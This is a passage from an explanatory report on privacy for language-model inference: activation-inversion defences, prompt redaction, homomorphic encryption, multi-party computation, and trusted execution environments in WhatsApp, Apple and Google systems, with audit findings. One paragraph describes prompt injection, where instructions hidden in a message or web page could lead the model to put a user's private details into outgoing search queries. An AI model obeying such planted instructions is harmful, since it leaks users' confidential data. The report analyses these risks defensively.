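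The average quality scores understate how much PriPert degrades answers, because they include style and clarity. With half the values set to zero, Qwen3-0.6B scored 3.82 for style but only 1.48 for completeness. The much larger Qwen3-30B had a combined accuracy and completeness score of 2.73 at that setting, compared with 3.75 when PriPert set only 10% of the values to zero. PriPert also needs 4.4 seconds of processing per 1,000 tokens on a powerful desktop graphics card, although protecting only the most revealing tokens could cut this to about 1.2 seconds.

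A better attack might defeat PriPert at moderate settings, because PriPert doesn't alter the values it keeps. If it sets half the numbers in a vector of 2,560 to zero, the server still receives 1,280 exact values. An attacker could guess tokens one at a time and compare only those values, which the true prompt should match exactly. ActInv's distance measure only partly ignores the zeros, because it also depends on the length of the whole guessed vector, including the entries that PriPert removed. Fan and Wang argue that the measure ignores the zeros and that ActInv therefore already handles them. They didn't report testing PriPert against SipIt, which would have been a natural starting point for a better attack.

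The reply can reveal a prompt even when an attack fails to reconstruct it. One test prompt asked why some people enjoy being scared while others avoid it. With 70% of the values at zero, ActInv's reconstruction was mostly gibberish. But the server still wrote the reply, which revealed the question by saying that some people enjoy the thrill of fear and others avoid horror films and roller coasters.

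### Shrinking the vectors at random

Ye and colleagues protect the prompt by changing how the layers on the device run. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, and in the early layers this hardly changes the vector's direction within the space of token embeddings. On Llama-3-8B, an attacker could therefore treat the activations after ten layers as embeddings, pick the nearest tokens without any search, and recover the prompt with a ROUGE-L score of 0.88.

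Their defence keeps ten layers on the device. After each of the first nine, it divides every token's vector by a random number slightly above 1. The next layer rescales its input, so the division barely changes what it calculates. But that layer adds its result to the smaller vector, so the original embedding makes up less of the total. After the tenth layer, the device multiplies every vector by a fixed number to compensate for the divisions.

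On five models, this reduced the score of a full search attack to between 0.39 and 0.49. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 77.8% to 72.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 54.8% to 46.8% for Mistral-7B. Accuracy fell less on most multiple-choice tests. The ten Llama layers use 4 gigabytes of memory, or 1 gigabyte when compressed to 4 bits.

Ye and colleagues tuned the method to keep ROUGE-L below 0.5, but that threshold is lenient. One reconstruction they show, from a passage about a motor-racing museum, scores 0.53 and still names Indianapolis and says that the museum moved into its current building. They also assume that nobody could guess the random divisors, but an attacker might be able to estimate them, since there are only nine per token and each token's vector has thousands of numbers. Qu and colleagues estimated unknown adapters together with the prompt, and a similar search might recover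 these divisors too.

### Rewriting the prompt

All the defences described so far need a provider that accepts activations. Someone using an ordinary cloud service can only change the text or decide not to send it. Agyemang and colleagues compared eight techniques on 1,300 synthetic prompts but properly tested only four: answering on the device, redaction, rephrasing by a local model, and random word replacement. Redaction swaps a detected name for a label such as PERSON_1 and restores it in the reply. The table shows the share of labelled sensitive passages that still appeared in the outgoing text, whole or as a fragment of at least four characters.

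| Technique | Personal details | Passwords and keys | Indirect identity | Proprietary code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | 15.3% | 31.8% | 95.0% | 58.5% |
| Redaction and rephrasing | 13.9% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 55.8% |
| Redaction and word noise (ε = 4) | 17.6% | 30.3% | 95.0% | 51.7% |
| Local answers where possible | 6.3% | 24.2% | 46.8% | 59.9% |
| Local answers, redaction and rephrasing | 0.6% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% |

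Most of the improvement on personal details came from prompts that never left the device. The other four techniques were split inference, trusted hardware and two forms of cryptography, and their scores are weak evidence about privacy. Split inference, for example, scored 0% because the outgoing request contained no words. The test sent random numbers in place of real activations, and nobody tried to recover text from them.

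Redaction is good at finding text with a fixed format, and it caught every email address and phone number, but it missed 12% of personal names and 26% of organisation names. It also made answers worse. In a test on 50 prompts full of personal details, a judge model preferred the answer from the original prompt over the answer from the redacted one 78% of the time.

"Indirect identity" means descriptions such as a company's finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. In a test of 20 of these, a small judge model classified 95% as still identifying the person after redaction and 100% after rephrasing. The sample is tiny, but the result makes sense because the relationships that identify the person are often what the prompt is about.

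Word noise did little because it changed so few words. The formula for the chance of replacing an eligible word is

p = 1 / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 4, e^ε is about 54.6, so the device replaces each eligible word with probability p = 1/55.6, or 1.8%. If all 11 words of the biopsy sentence are eligible, the sentence has an 82% chance of being sent unchanged, and "biopsy" has a 98.2% chance of being kept. At ε = 2, the device replaces 12% of words. With a simpler detector that missed all names, this replacement rate reduced the share of personal details sent word for word only from 60% to 49%. The server can also try to undo the changes. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) describes attacks that ask a language model such as GPT-4 to restore the original words from their context.

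The formula is also weaker than its ε suggests. It gives the usual differential privacy guarantee for a choice between two words. For K possible words, the standard method, called randomised response, keeps the true one with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

With 1,000 possible words and ε = 4, it would keep the true word only 5% of the time. That would give real protection, but the prompt would make little sense.

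*PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies randomised response only to names, places, dates and similar details, and only in prompts of medium sensitivity. A program on the device scores each prompt, sends harmless ones to the cloud unchanged and keeps the most sensitive ones local. For those in between, the cloud model writes an outline from the altered prompt, and a small local model combines it with the original prompt to produce the answer. In the paper's example, a trip to New York in August with a friend called Alice becomes a trip to "Bibury Town in 2006 with my friend Monday".

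| Method | Time | Energy used by the device | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the cloud | 5.1 s | 296 J | 8.14 |
| PRISM | 7.9 s | 687 J | 6.88 |
| Noise on every token | 20.6 s | 1,708 J | 5.72 |
| Everything on the device | 17.8 s | 1,574 J | 5.09 |

PRISM gets part of this advantage by sending some prompts unprotected, and a quarter of the 160 test prompts were general-knowledge questions. Zhan and colleagues didn't attack the system or report how often it sent a sensitive prompt to the cloud by mistake. They also say a larger ε gives a sensitive category more protection, but in their formula a larger ε means less noise.

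SharedRequest hides the private detail among decoys instead of removing it. A user asking for career advice for someone in cybersecurity encrypts the word "cybersecurity" so that only the provider can read it, and sends the request through an intermediary. The intermediary groups similar requests from many users, adds versions with other occupations, and passes the shuffled batch to the provider. The provider sees all the occupations but not who asked or which ones are real. Mai and colleagues report over 20% higher utility than earlier word-noise methods, and costs up to 5.6 times lower than sending the decoys separately for each user. The basic design fails if the intermediary and the provider work together. It also suits common questions with one or two private details. It is less suited to a question about a Friday biopsy that the user's sister doesn't know about, because few other people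 are likely to send a similar one.

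## Can a server run a model on text it never decrypts?

Cryptography can let a server compute on the exact prompt while the prompt stays hidden, whereas adding noise to the prompt or rewriting it usually makes the answers worse well before it makes the text safe. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the user's device encrypts the prompt, the server runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and the device decrypts the result. According to *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026), the server learns nothing about the input, the output or anything in between unless someone cracks the encryption. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) splits every number among several servers, so that no server can read the text alone. Researchers have run language models with both methods, but the models were fairly small and ran slowly.

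### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

Suppose a device wants a server to add and multiply the digits 3 and 2 without learning either of them. The device chooses a secret key, p = 10,007. To encrypt a digit m, it picks a small random number e and a larger one q, and computes

c = m + 10e + pq

With e = 2 and q = 41, the digit 3 becomes 410,310. With e = 3 and q = 58, the digit 2 becomes 580,438. The server receives only these two large numbers.

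The server adds them and returns 990,748. The device divides this by p, gets a remainder of 55, and keeps the last digit, 5. The server can also multiply them, which gives 238,159,515,780. Dividing that by p leaves a remainder of 736, so the last digit is 6. Both answers are right because taking the remainder removes the multiples of p, and multiples of 10 don't affect the last digit.

The term 10e is called noise. Without it, every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of p, and a few of them would be enough to work out the key. But noise grows with each operation. The remainders 23 and 32 gave 55 when added and 736 when multiplied. If the server multiplies that product by the encrypted 3 once more, the remainder should be 736 × 23 = 16,928. That is larger than p, so the device gets 6,921 instead and reads the last digit as 1, when the correct digit is 8 (3 × 2 × 3 = 18).

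Cryptographers proposed computing on encrypted data in 1978, but the first scheme to allow an unlimited number of operations was Craig Gentry's in 2009 (Chillotti, 2025, *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, lecture at the Collège de France). Gentry removed the limit with bootstrapping, in which the server runs the decryption formula on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a new encryption of the same number with less noise, and the server never sees the number.

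Modern schemes use polynomials instead of single integers. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, use one called CKKS, which can pack tens of thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. A ciphertext is a pair (a, b), where a is random and

b = −a·s + m + e (mod Q)

Here s is the secret key, m is the message, e is the noise, and Q is a very large number. The device computes a·s + b to get m + e. This is close enough to m for a language model.

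These schemes are secure only if it is hard to find s from many such pairs. This problem is known as Ring Learning With Errors, and nobody has proved that it is hard. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They haven't named the algorithms (Torpey, 2026, *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws*). The US National Security Agency has responded by urging a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Much of that cryptography relies on problems closely related to Ring Learning With Errors, so the flaws are probably in other kinds of cryptography.

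### Why language models are expensive to encrypt

The server knows the model's parameters, so in most of a layer it multiplies encrypted numbers by known ones, which takes relatively little compute. Attention is harder because it multiplies queries by keys, and both are computed from the encrypted prompt.

In CKKS, every multiplication also uses up part of Q. After enough multiplications in a row, the server has to bootstrap before it can continue. Bootstrapping is much slower than the other operations and often accounts for a large share of the total running time.

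CKKS can only add and multiply, so it can compute polynomials but not the exponentials and divisions in softmax. The server has to replace these with polynomials that give nearly the same values. A simple one for the exponential is

eˣ ≈ 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6

The cubic approximation 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 gives 0.33 at x = −1, where the true value of eˣ is 0.37. At x = −10 it gives about −126, and the true value is almost zero. Covering a wider range requires a polynomial of higher degree, which needs more multiplications and therefore more bootstrapping.

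For softmax, Park and colleagues first make the range smaller. They shift the inputs to lie below zero, divide them by 4 and apply a polynomial of degree 15, which gives yᵢ ≈ exp(xᵢ/4). They then perform the following step twice:

yᵢ ← (yᵢ / ‖y‖)²

where ‖y‖ is the length of the vector y. Squaring twice undoes the division by 4, and dividing by the length makes the results add up to 1, as softmax requires. The division needs a polynomial of its own, of degree 128.

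A few very large internal values in language models make the ranges wider than they need to be. In Llama-2-7B, the inputs to one normalisation step reached 2,244. These values appear where certain special tokens first occur, so Park and colleagues put those tokens in front of every prompt and compute their part of the KV cache in advance, without encryption. This reduced the largest input to 7.65. They also rotate the vectors inside the model, which spreads a large value over many positions without changing the model's output. In an unencrypted simulation of CKKS's rounding and noise, Llama-2-7B predicted text as well as the original, so FHE, unlike the noise defences, need not make the answers noticeably worse.

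### Splitting each number between two servers

MPC avoids most of this heavy arithmetic by using more than one server. Suppose a device wants servers A and B to compute with the numbers 7 and 5. Everyone keeps only the last two digits of each result, so 107 counts as 7. To split 7, the device picks a random number, 62, for server A and gives server B 45, because 62 + 45 = 107. It splits 5 into 91 and 14 in the same way. Each server's shares look random, so neither server can learn anything about the original numbers from its own shares.

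To add the numbers, each server adds its own shares and keeps the last two digits. A gets 53 and B gets 59. The device adds these to get 112 and keeps the last two digits, 12. To multiply 7 by a known weight of 3, each server triples its share of 7 and again keeps the last two digits. A gets 86 and B gets 35, which the device adds to get 121, or 21 after dropping the hundreds digit.

Multiplying two hidden numbers x and y is harder, because part of the product depends on shares held by different servers. One common method uses two random numbers, a and b, and their product. Neither server knows these numbers, but both hold shares of them. The servers work out d = x − a and f = y − b together and reveal the results, which look random. Then they use

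xy = df + d·b + f·a + ab

The two servers must exchange messages before each can compute its share of the right-hand side alone. A language model requires such exchanges throughout every layer, for every token it generates. That is why the cryptographic systems in the earlier BERT-Base test sent gigabytes of data between machines for one short prompt. The shuffling schemes were meant to avoid this traffic, but they gave up much of the security. Addition requires no such exchanges, so related techniques are much more practical for secure aggregation, which sums updates from many devices.

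If A and B combine their shares, they can read everything, and the user would have no way of knowing. The protection therefore depends on how strong the two operators' reasons are for not cooperating. Two companies that rent machines from the same cloud provider would be a poor choice. The user's own device can replace one server, but it then has to stay connected and compute its part of every layer. FHE needs only one server and very little communication, which is the main reason Park and colleagues prefer it.

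### Nearly an hour for 100 tokens

Park and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on eight NVIDIA RTX 4090s, which are powerful consumer graphics cards. Their system accepts up to 4,096 input tokens, but the device encrypts only the last 128 and the server can read the rest. Processing the input takes 85 seconds and produces the first token of the reply. Each further token takes 33 seconds, so a reply of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, takes

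85 + 99 × 33 = 3,352 seconds

which is about 56 minutes.

Even this figure is an estimate, made by timing one of the model's 32 layers and multiplying by 32. It leaves out the step that picks each token from the scores. The user's device could decrypt the scores and pick the token, but it would then have to send an encrypted token back each time. More graphics cards would not speed up the reply much. Going from four cards to eight reduced the time per layer from 4.5 to 2.7 seconds for the input, but only from 1.18 to 1.03 seconds for each new token.

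The limit of 128 encrypted tokens suits a short private question about a long public document. "My biopsy is on Friday and my sister does not know" would fit, but a medical record wouldn't. The server can also guess the topic from the text it can read, such as a hospital leaflet about biopsies that the user puts before the encrypted question.

Earlier systems were slower or handled much less text. *EncryptedLLM* (2025) used a graphics card to run GPT-2, a far smaller model, over 200 times faster than on an ordinary processor. Park and colleagues also give times for the NEXUS and MOAI systems, and for work by Jayashankar and colleagues and by Moon and colleagues. The A100, H100 and B200 in the table are successive generations of NVIDIA's data-centre graphics cards.

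| System | Model | Encrypted input tokens | Hardware | Time to process the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS | Llama-3-8B | 8 | 4 A100s | 52 s per token |
| MOAI | Llama-3-8B | 8 | 1 A100 | 225 s |
| Moon and colleagues | BERT-Base | 128 | 1 A100 | 602 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 8 H100s | 295 s |
| | | | 8 B200s | 134 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 128, after up to 3,968 readable ones | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 s |

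*Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026), a tutorial for database researchers, says existing systems "remain far from practical deployment".

### What the faster systems encrypt

Abdennebi, Kara and Lahlou (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption on Llama 3 model for privacy preserving LLM inference*, report up to 80 tokens per second on an ordinary desktop processor without a graphics card, about 2,600 times the speed of Park and colleagues' system.

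Llama 3 has 32 layers, and attention in each layer is split into 32 parallel parts, called heads. In the fast version, the server computes only one head of the first layer on encrypted data. It sends the result to the user's machine, which decrypts it and runs the other 31 layers. This may well keep the text private, but a machine that can run 31 of the 32 layers has little need for a server. If the server ran those layers instead, it would receive unencrypted activations, from which an attacker can recover most of the prompt.

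The other results are also weaker than they appear. The reported 98% accuracy allows 500 candidates for each token, and with only one candidate, accuracy is 47%. On the fastest machine, a run took 0.237 seconds with encryption and 0.239 seconds in a simulation mode that encrypts nothing. Abdennebi and colleagues describe that mode as a way to avoid the significant overhead of real FHE, so I doubt that the timings captured the encrypted work at all. A second version, which encrypts much more of the attention, needed about 95 times as many bootstrapping operations per token.

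On 30 November 2026, Belfort, a spin-off from the Belgian cryptography lab COSIC, released Bel-0, a public chatbot that it says runs all of Llama 3.1 8B under FHE on eight B200s. According to the company's announcement, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), the chatbot starts answering within five seconds and generates about two tokens per second. *Current limitations*, a page of Belfort's white paper, gives the speed as 1.7 tokens per second, at which a 100-token reply takes about a minute.

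Some of the improvement over Park and colleagues' 56 minutes comes from better hardware and shorter texts. Bel-0 accepts prompts of up to 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together can't exceed 513. It serves one user at a time and can't take follow-up questions. Belfort calls it the first language model to run entirely on encrypted data, but Cornami (2025) had announced an FHE-based language model with its partner DESILO more than a year earlier.

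Bel-0 doesn't yet protect real secrets. All its users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it. Anyone who obtains an encrypted prompt, including Belfort, can therefore decrypt it. This contradicts De Poorter's statement in the announcement that only the user holds the key. On the chatbot's front page, *Encrypted chat*, Belfort invites people to ask "what you'd never tell the cloud" and suggests lab results as a topic, but also tells them not to submit real sensitive data.

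The preview uses a shared key as a shortcut, and testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys. But for each secret key, the server needs about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys, the extra data that lets it multiply and bootstrap. Each user would have to upload these once, which would take five hours at 20 megabits per second.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. Belfort estimates that a B200 shared by several users would generate 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $357 per million tokens. Cloud providers commonly charge less than a dollar per million for an unencrypted model of this size. Many laptops can also run Llama 3.1 8B faster than Bel-0, without revealing anything to a provider. FHE will be much more useful if it becomes practical for models too large to run at home. Belfort aims to support models with 27 billion and then 70 billion parameters, and hopes to be cheaper than in-house hardware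 by 2029. Until then, someone who needs a large model can use a server with a trusted execution environment, which costs far less than FHE but requires trust in the hardware.

### What the server can still see and do

Even with a separate key for each user, the server would know when a request arrived, which network address it came from and how large it was. A Bel-0 request involves about 0.5 megabytes of traffic, or 1.4 megabytes if the server streams a 100-token answer. Each streamed token adds about 9 kilobytes, so an eavesdropper can count the tokens.

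The attacks that guess words from packet sizes should fail, though, because the size of a ciphertext doesn't depend on the word inside it. The server's speed should also reveal little, since the server performs the same operations whatever the encrypted numbers are. A device can hide the length of a short prompt by padding it to 128 tokens. Hiding the length of the reply wastes more computation, because the server can't detect when the reply is finished. The device must either signal it to stop, which reveals the length, or let it generate the same number of tokens every time.

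FHE also doesn't show that the server did what the user asked. In the toy example, the server could double 410,310, the encryption of 3, and the device would decrypt the result as 6 with no sign of an error. Similarly, a provider could run a smaller model to save money, or one altered to give bad advice. Belfort acknowledges that Bel-0 offers no proof of correct computation, and points out that ordinary cloud services don't either.

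An app that uses CKKS shouldn't share the raw numbers it decrypts, even when the answer itself is harmless. The device recovers m + e by computing a·s + b, and the server already has a and b. If the server also learned the exact value of m + e, for instance from an automatic error report, it could usually solve for the secret key s and read everything encrypted with it.

Once the user's device decrypts the answer, the text is as exposed on that machine as a chat with a local model. The encryption also doesn't cover web searches. The server can only produce an encrypted query, which a normal search engine can't read, so the user's device would have to decrypt the query and send it to the search company.

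## Can an encrypted messaging app use a model on a server and keep its promise?

WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage promise that only the people in a chat can read it. They rely on end-to-end encryption (E2EE), in which only the participants' devices hold the keys. But a language model that summarises a chat or drafts a reply needs readable text, and the better models are too large for a phone. Fully homomorphic encryption could let a server run the model on encrypted text, but it is still too slow and expensive for an app with billions of users. Meta, Apple and Google instead use trusted execution environments (TEEs). The text leaves the phone encrypted, and a hardware-isolated part of the company's server decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

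Meta says that it can't read messages sent this way. Civil-liberties groups doubt that a company can lock itself out of hardware it owns.

### What end-to-end encryption covers

In an encrypted chat, the sender's phone encrypts each message, the company's server passes it on without being able to read it, and the recipient's phone decrypts it. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, stress that the guarantee covers more than the words themselves. An outsider should learn nothing about the content, not even its first letter or whether it contains the word "biopsy". If m is a message, c is its encrypted form and f(m) is any fact about it, then

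P[an outsider works out f(m) from c] ≤ P[an outsider guesses f(m) from the length of m] + negligible

where the last term is too small to matter in practice. By this standard, a summary of a message needs the same protection as the message. So does a single bit that records whether a filter took the message for a scam.

In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) point out that nothing can guarantee what happens to a message once it has arrived on a phone. An assistant on the recipient's device may read the message along with everything else there. For example, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* describes a plug-in that connects ChatGPT's Mac app to Apple's Messages.

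One participant's assistant can expose everyone else's messages in the chat. Suppose someone sends "My biopsy is on Friday and my sister does not know" to a friend who has connected a cloud assistant to the chat. The assistant's provider may receive the message, and the sender, who chose an encrypted app and never used the assistant, normally has no way to find out.

Messaging apps can reduce this risk but can't remove it. In November 2026, Signal updated its iOS and Android apps to try to block AI agents from reading chats. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, welcomes that the block is on by default. Reuter (2026), in *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen*, considers the problem too fundamental for these safeguards to solve. An app can use only the controls that the operating system offers. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, has warned that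 if Apple or Google built a cloud assistant into the operating system, Signal's developers could do nothing to keep chats private. EFF wants phone makers to keep such AI away from encrypted conversations unless the user opts in.

WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting stops everyone in a chat from using its messages for WhatsApp's AI features, but a participant can still copy the text into another company's chatbot.

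### On the phone, on an ordinary server or in a TEE

An assistant that runs entirely on the phone fits E2EE best, because the phone can already read the messages. Meta (2026) reports that WhatsApp's scam detection runs on the device and that message content never leaves it. The phone does send a few signals to a TEE so that Meta can check whether the feature catches real scams, and the TEE releases only anonymous totals protected by differential privacy. If one of those signals records that the model flagged a message, a fact about that message has left the phone, which the strict definition of E2EE forbids. This still exposes far less than sending the message would.

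If the model runs on an ordinary server, the server's operator can read whatever the user sends to it. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains that before Meta extended its TEE system to chats in May 2026, questions to Meta AI inside WhatsApp reached Meta's servers in readable form. Messages between people remained encrypted, but mentioning @Meta AI in the same window started an ordinary cloud conversation.

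Knodel and colleagues make four recommendations for apps that offer both encryption and AI:

- **Training:** Don't use encrypted messages to train a model that other people share.
- **Processing:** Process messages on the user's device where possible. Elsewhere, no third party may be able to see or use them without breaking the encryption, and the provider may use them only to answer that user's request.
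- **Disclosure:** Don't advertise a service as end-to-end encrypted, without qualification, if a third party uses message content by default.
- **Consent:** Leave AI features off until the user opts in, and take account of the other people in a group.

The training rule is absolute because a shared model may reveal what it learned to anyone who can query it. According to a Tech Policy Press summary of the work, differential privacy reduces this risk but doesn't meet the standard of end-to-end encryption.

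A TEE is harder to classify under the processing rule. Meta can't see the messages if the hardware and software work as intended, but "without breaking the encryption" normally means without defeating the mathematics, and here it also means without defeating the defences of a physical machine. The Tech Policy Press summary concludes that TEEs fall short of strict E2EE confidentiality.

| Where the assistant runs | Who else could read the text | What the protection depends on |
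|---|---|---|
| On the phone | Other software on the phone | The phone and the app |
| Ordinary server | The provider, and anyone who hacks it or can compel it to hand over data | The provider's policies and security |
| Server with a TEE | Anyone who defeats the TEE | The chip makers, the software in the TEE and the outside companies that check or relay requests |

### A WhatsApp request, step by step

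Meta's system is called Private Processing. Meta (2025) first described it in April 2025, and WhatsApp began by using it to summarise messages and suggest wording. The server runs a confidential virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer inside the real one. An AMD processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that other software on the server can't read it, and the model runs on NVIDIA H100 graphics cards. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, explains what happens when someone asks for a summary:

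1. The phone gets an anonymous credential from Meta. It shows that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app, but not whose app it is.
2. The phone downloads public keys from Fastly, an independent network company. If Meta handed them out itself, it could give one user a special key and recognise that user later.
3. The phone sends a connection request through Fastly's relay. Fastly knows the phone's network address but can't read the request. It removes the address and passes the request to Meta, which checks the credential and picks a TEE by region and load.
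4. The TEE creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. AMD's security processor then signs a report on the TEE. The report covers a nonce, a random number that the phone has just chosen for this connection.
5. The phone verifies the report. It also checks that Cloudflare, another network company, has recorded the TEE's software in a public log. If any check fails, the phone sends no messages.
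6. The phone and the TEE agree on a temporary key that nobody else has. The phone uses it to encrypt the messages and sends them.
7. Software inside the TEE decrypts the messages, runs the model and encrypts the summary for the phone. It writes nothing to storage and loses access to the messages when the session ends.

The signed report in step 4 is the attestation. In simplified form, it is

R = Sign_chip(H(software), H(public key), H(nonce, log signatures), firmware version)

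H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Only a key specific to the processor can produce the signature. AMD certifies that key, and the WhatsApp app contains the AMD root key needed to check that certification.

Each part of R rules out a different deception. The software's fingerprint, called the measurement, changes if anyone alters the program. The public key's fingerprint ties the report to this connection, so an impostor can't present a genuine TEE's report with its own key. The nonce stops anyone from reusing an old report. The firmware version shows whether the processor has the latest security fixes.

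An attestation identifies the software but can't show that it does what Meta claims. The public log is meant to let outsiders check. Meta has to submit every version to Cloudflare before phones will accept it, so it can't secretly run a special version for one person. Outside researchers should then be able to inspect the program that matches each fingerprint. Meta commits to giving eligible researchers every program that runs in the TEE but keeps the model and its standing instructions private.

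Cloudflare's log is weaker than the public logs that browsers use to check website certificates. Those logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that lets outsiders detect if someone has removed or changed an entry. Cloudflare's log has no such tree, according to a footnote in Meta's white paper, so users have to trust Cloudflare to keep it properly.

The system handles deletion mostly by not storing anything. The TEE discards the KV cache after each request, which also prevents other customers from probing it. The phone therefore resends the whole conversation history with each new message.

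### What still leaves the TEE

To get current information, the model can write a search query and send it out of the TEE in plain text. The query passes through Meta's ordinary servers to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, doesn't attach the user's identity, and lets users see the queries or turn searching off. But the whole biopsy sentence would fit into one query, and a name in the text would identify the user anyway. Zuckerberg's comparison with encrypted messages, which even Meta can't read, therefore doesn't hold for search queries.

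The white paper is also inconsistent about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a message or web page. Meta says in one place that such an attack can't expose data because the features share nothing with anyone else, but in another it gives prompt injection as a reason for limiting the number of searches. The second statement is more convincing, because hidden instructions could tell the model to put private details into a search query. Those details would go to Meta and the search engine, though not directly to the attacker.

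The relay doesn't always hide the user's address either. Some features use the relay only to choose a TEE, and the phone then connects directly through Meta's network. Meta may then see the address, but not the encrypted content. An observer may also learn something from the size of the traffic, as with any chatbot.

### Apple's and Google's systems

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, almost a year before Meta described its own system. Christakis and Swire consider the two designs essentially the same. In both, the phone checks an attestation before it sends anything, and the server's operator cannot read the text. According to 9to5Mac, Meta also copied Apple's stateless processing and its promise that outsiders could verify the system. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own TPU chips in a similar protected environment.

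The systems differ in who makes the hardware. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes a TEE as a way to separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. This description fits Meta, whose employees would have to defeat protections designed by AMD and NVIDIA. It fits Apple less well, because Apple designs the server chips, writes their software and makes the phones that check them. Google's TPUs raise the same concern. Making everything in-house leaves fewer gaps between different companies' products, but users then have to trust a single company not to build in a backdoor.

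Apple has gone further than Meta in opening its system to inspection. It publishes the software images for its production servers, and researchers can run them on an ordinary Mac. This helps outsiders find mistakes and deliberate backdoors in the software, but it doesn't let them inspect the chips.

### A small cost in speed for large models

TEEs are practical because the model inside works on decrypted data, so the graphics card calculates at normal speed. The extra work comes mainly from encrypting what passes between the graphics card and the main processor. Biderman, Narayan and Ré measured this in *Mind the Trust Gap* with Minions, a research prototype that connects a local device to a TEE with an NVIDIA H100.

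With a 32-billion-parameter model and inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the TEE added less than 1% to the response time. Small models slowed down more because they compute for less time between data transfers. When the server handled 4 to 16 requests at once, a 3-billion-parameter model slowed by about 28.5% and an 8-billion-parameter one by about 4.6%. Checking the attestation also took 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat.

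A commercial service might see a larger slowdown. The slowdown grew significantly when the server handled 32 or more requests together. Biderman and colleagues consider such large batches untypical of chat, but a busy provider might use them to save money. They also tested models that fit on one graphics card, whereas the largest models need several that constantly exchange data. Nobody has audited the prototype, and its users have to trust Microsoft's Azure cloud because part of the software is closed. The prototype therefore gives a good idea of the speed of a TEE but not of the security of a finished product.

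### What the auditors found

The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Private Processing in 2025, before it launched. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 problems: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. In April 2026 the firm explained the most instructive ones in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

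Two of the high-severity problems involved data that the TEE used but the measurement left out. In the first case, the virtual machine loaded a configuration file after the processor had measured the software. The file could set environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. One of them, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load extra code into a program. A dishonest Meta employee could have used it to add code that copied every message to another server. The attestation would still have been valid, so the user's phone would not have detected the change.

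The second case involved ACPI tables, which list a computer's hardware for its operating system. The tables came from the hypervisor, the software that manages the server's virtual machines and that a TEE is supposed to keep out. A malicious hypervisor could have listed a fake device with access to any part of the protected memory. When the virtual machine started, it would have let that device read messages and encryption keys, again without changing the attestation.

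Meta now allows only harmless characters in environment variables and explicitly checks for dangerous ones such as LD_PRELOAD. It also wrote a new start-up program that verifies the ACPI tables, so that any tampering changes the measurement. Other high-severity problems affected the remaining parts of the attestation:

| Problem | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The report contained no nonce | Break into one TEE once, then reuse its report and keys on a fake server indefinitely | Each report now includes a nonce from the phone |
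| The phone believed the firmware version that the processor reported | Run old firmware with known flaws and claim that it was up to date | The phone checks the version against a certificate signed by AMD |
| The phone accepted any genuine AMD chip, not just Meta's | Impersonate Meta with a compromised chip from elsewhere | Meta publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log |
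| The model servers didn't verify the graphics card's attestation | Attach a card without the required protection | The virtual machine checks the card at start-up and shuts down if the check fails |

The firmware check matters because attackers can keep exploiting an old flaw for a long time. Unmitigated Risk's history of TEEs notes that in 2022, some vulnerable machines still passed attestation as trusted months after researchers disclosed their flaws.

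Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly. It chose to leave the other eight, all of low or informational severity. Christakis and Swire write that Meta remedied all eight high-severity problems. That may be slightly generous, because one of the high-severity problems was that outsiders couldn't rebuild the virtual machine from its source code to confirm that they matched. Trail of Bits says Meta has made progress on this but full reproducibility remains difficult.

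The audit is good evidence that the system was safer at launch than before the review, but weaker evidence that no similar mistakes remain. Trail of Bits (2025) describes the infrastructure review as an assessment at one point in time, and Meta releases new virtual machine images every week. A second firm, NCC Group (2025), spent 115 person-days reviewing the message-summarisation service, according to Christakis and Swire. It confirmed from the source code that the service stores nothing, but noted that users are anonymous only if Meta and the relay company don't cooperate. Both reports came out before Incognito Chat, Meta's private chatbot, launched in May 2026.

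### Attacks on the hardware itself

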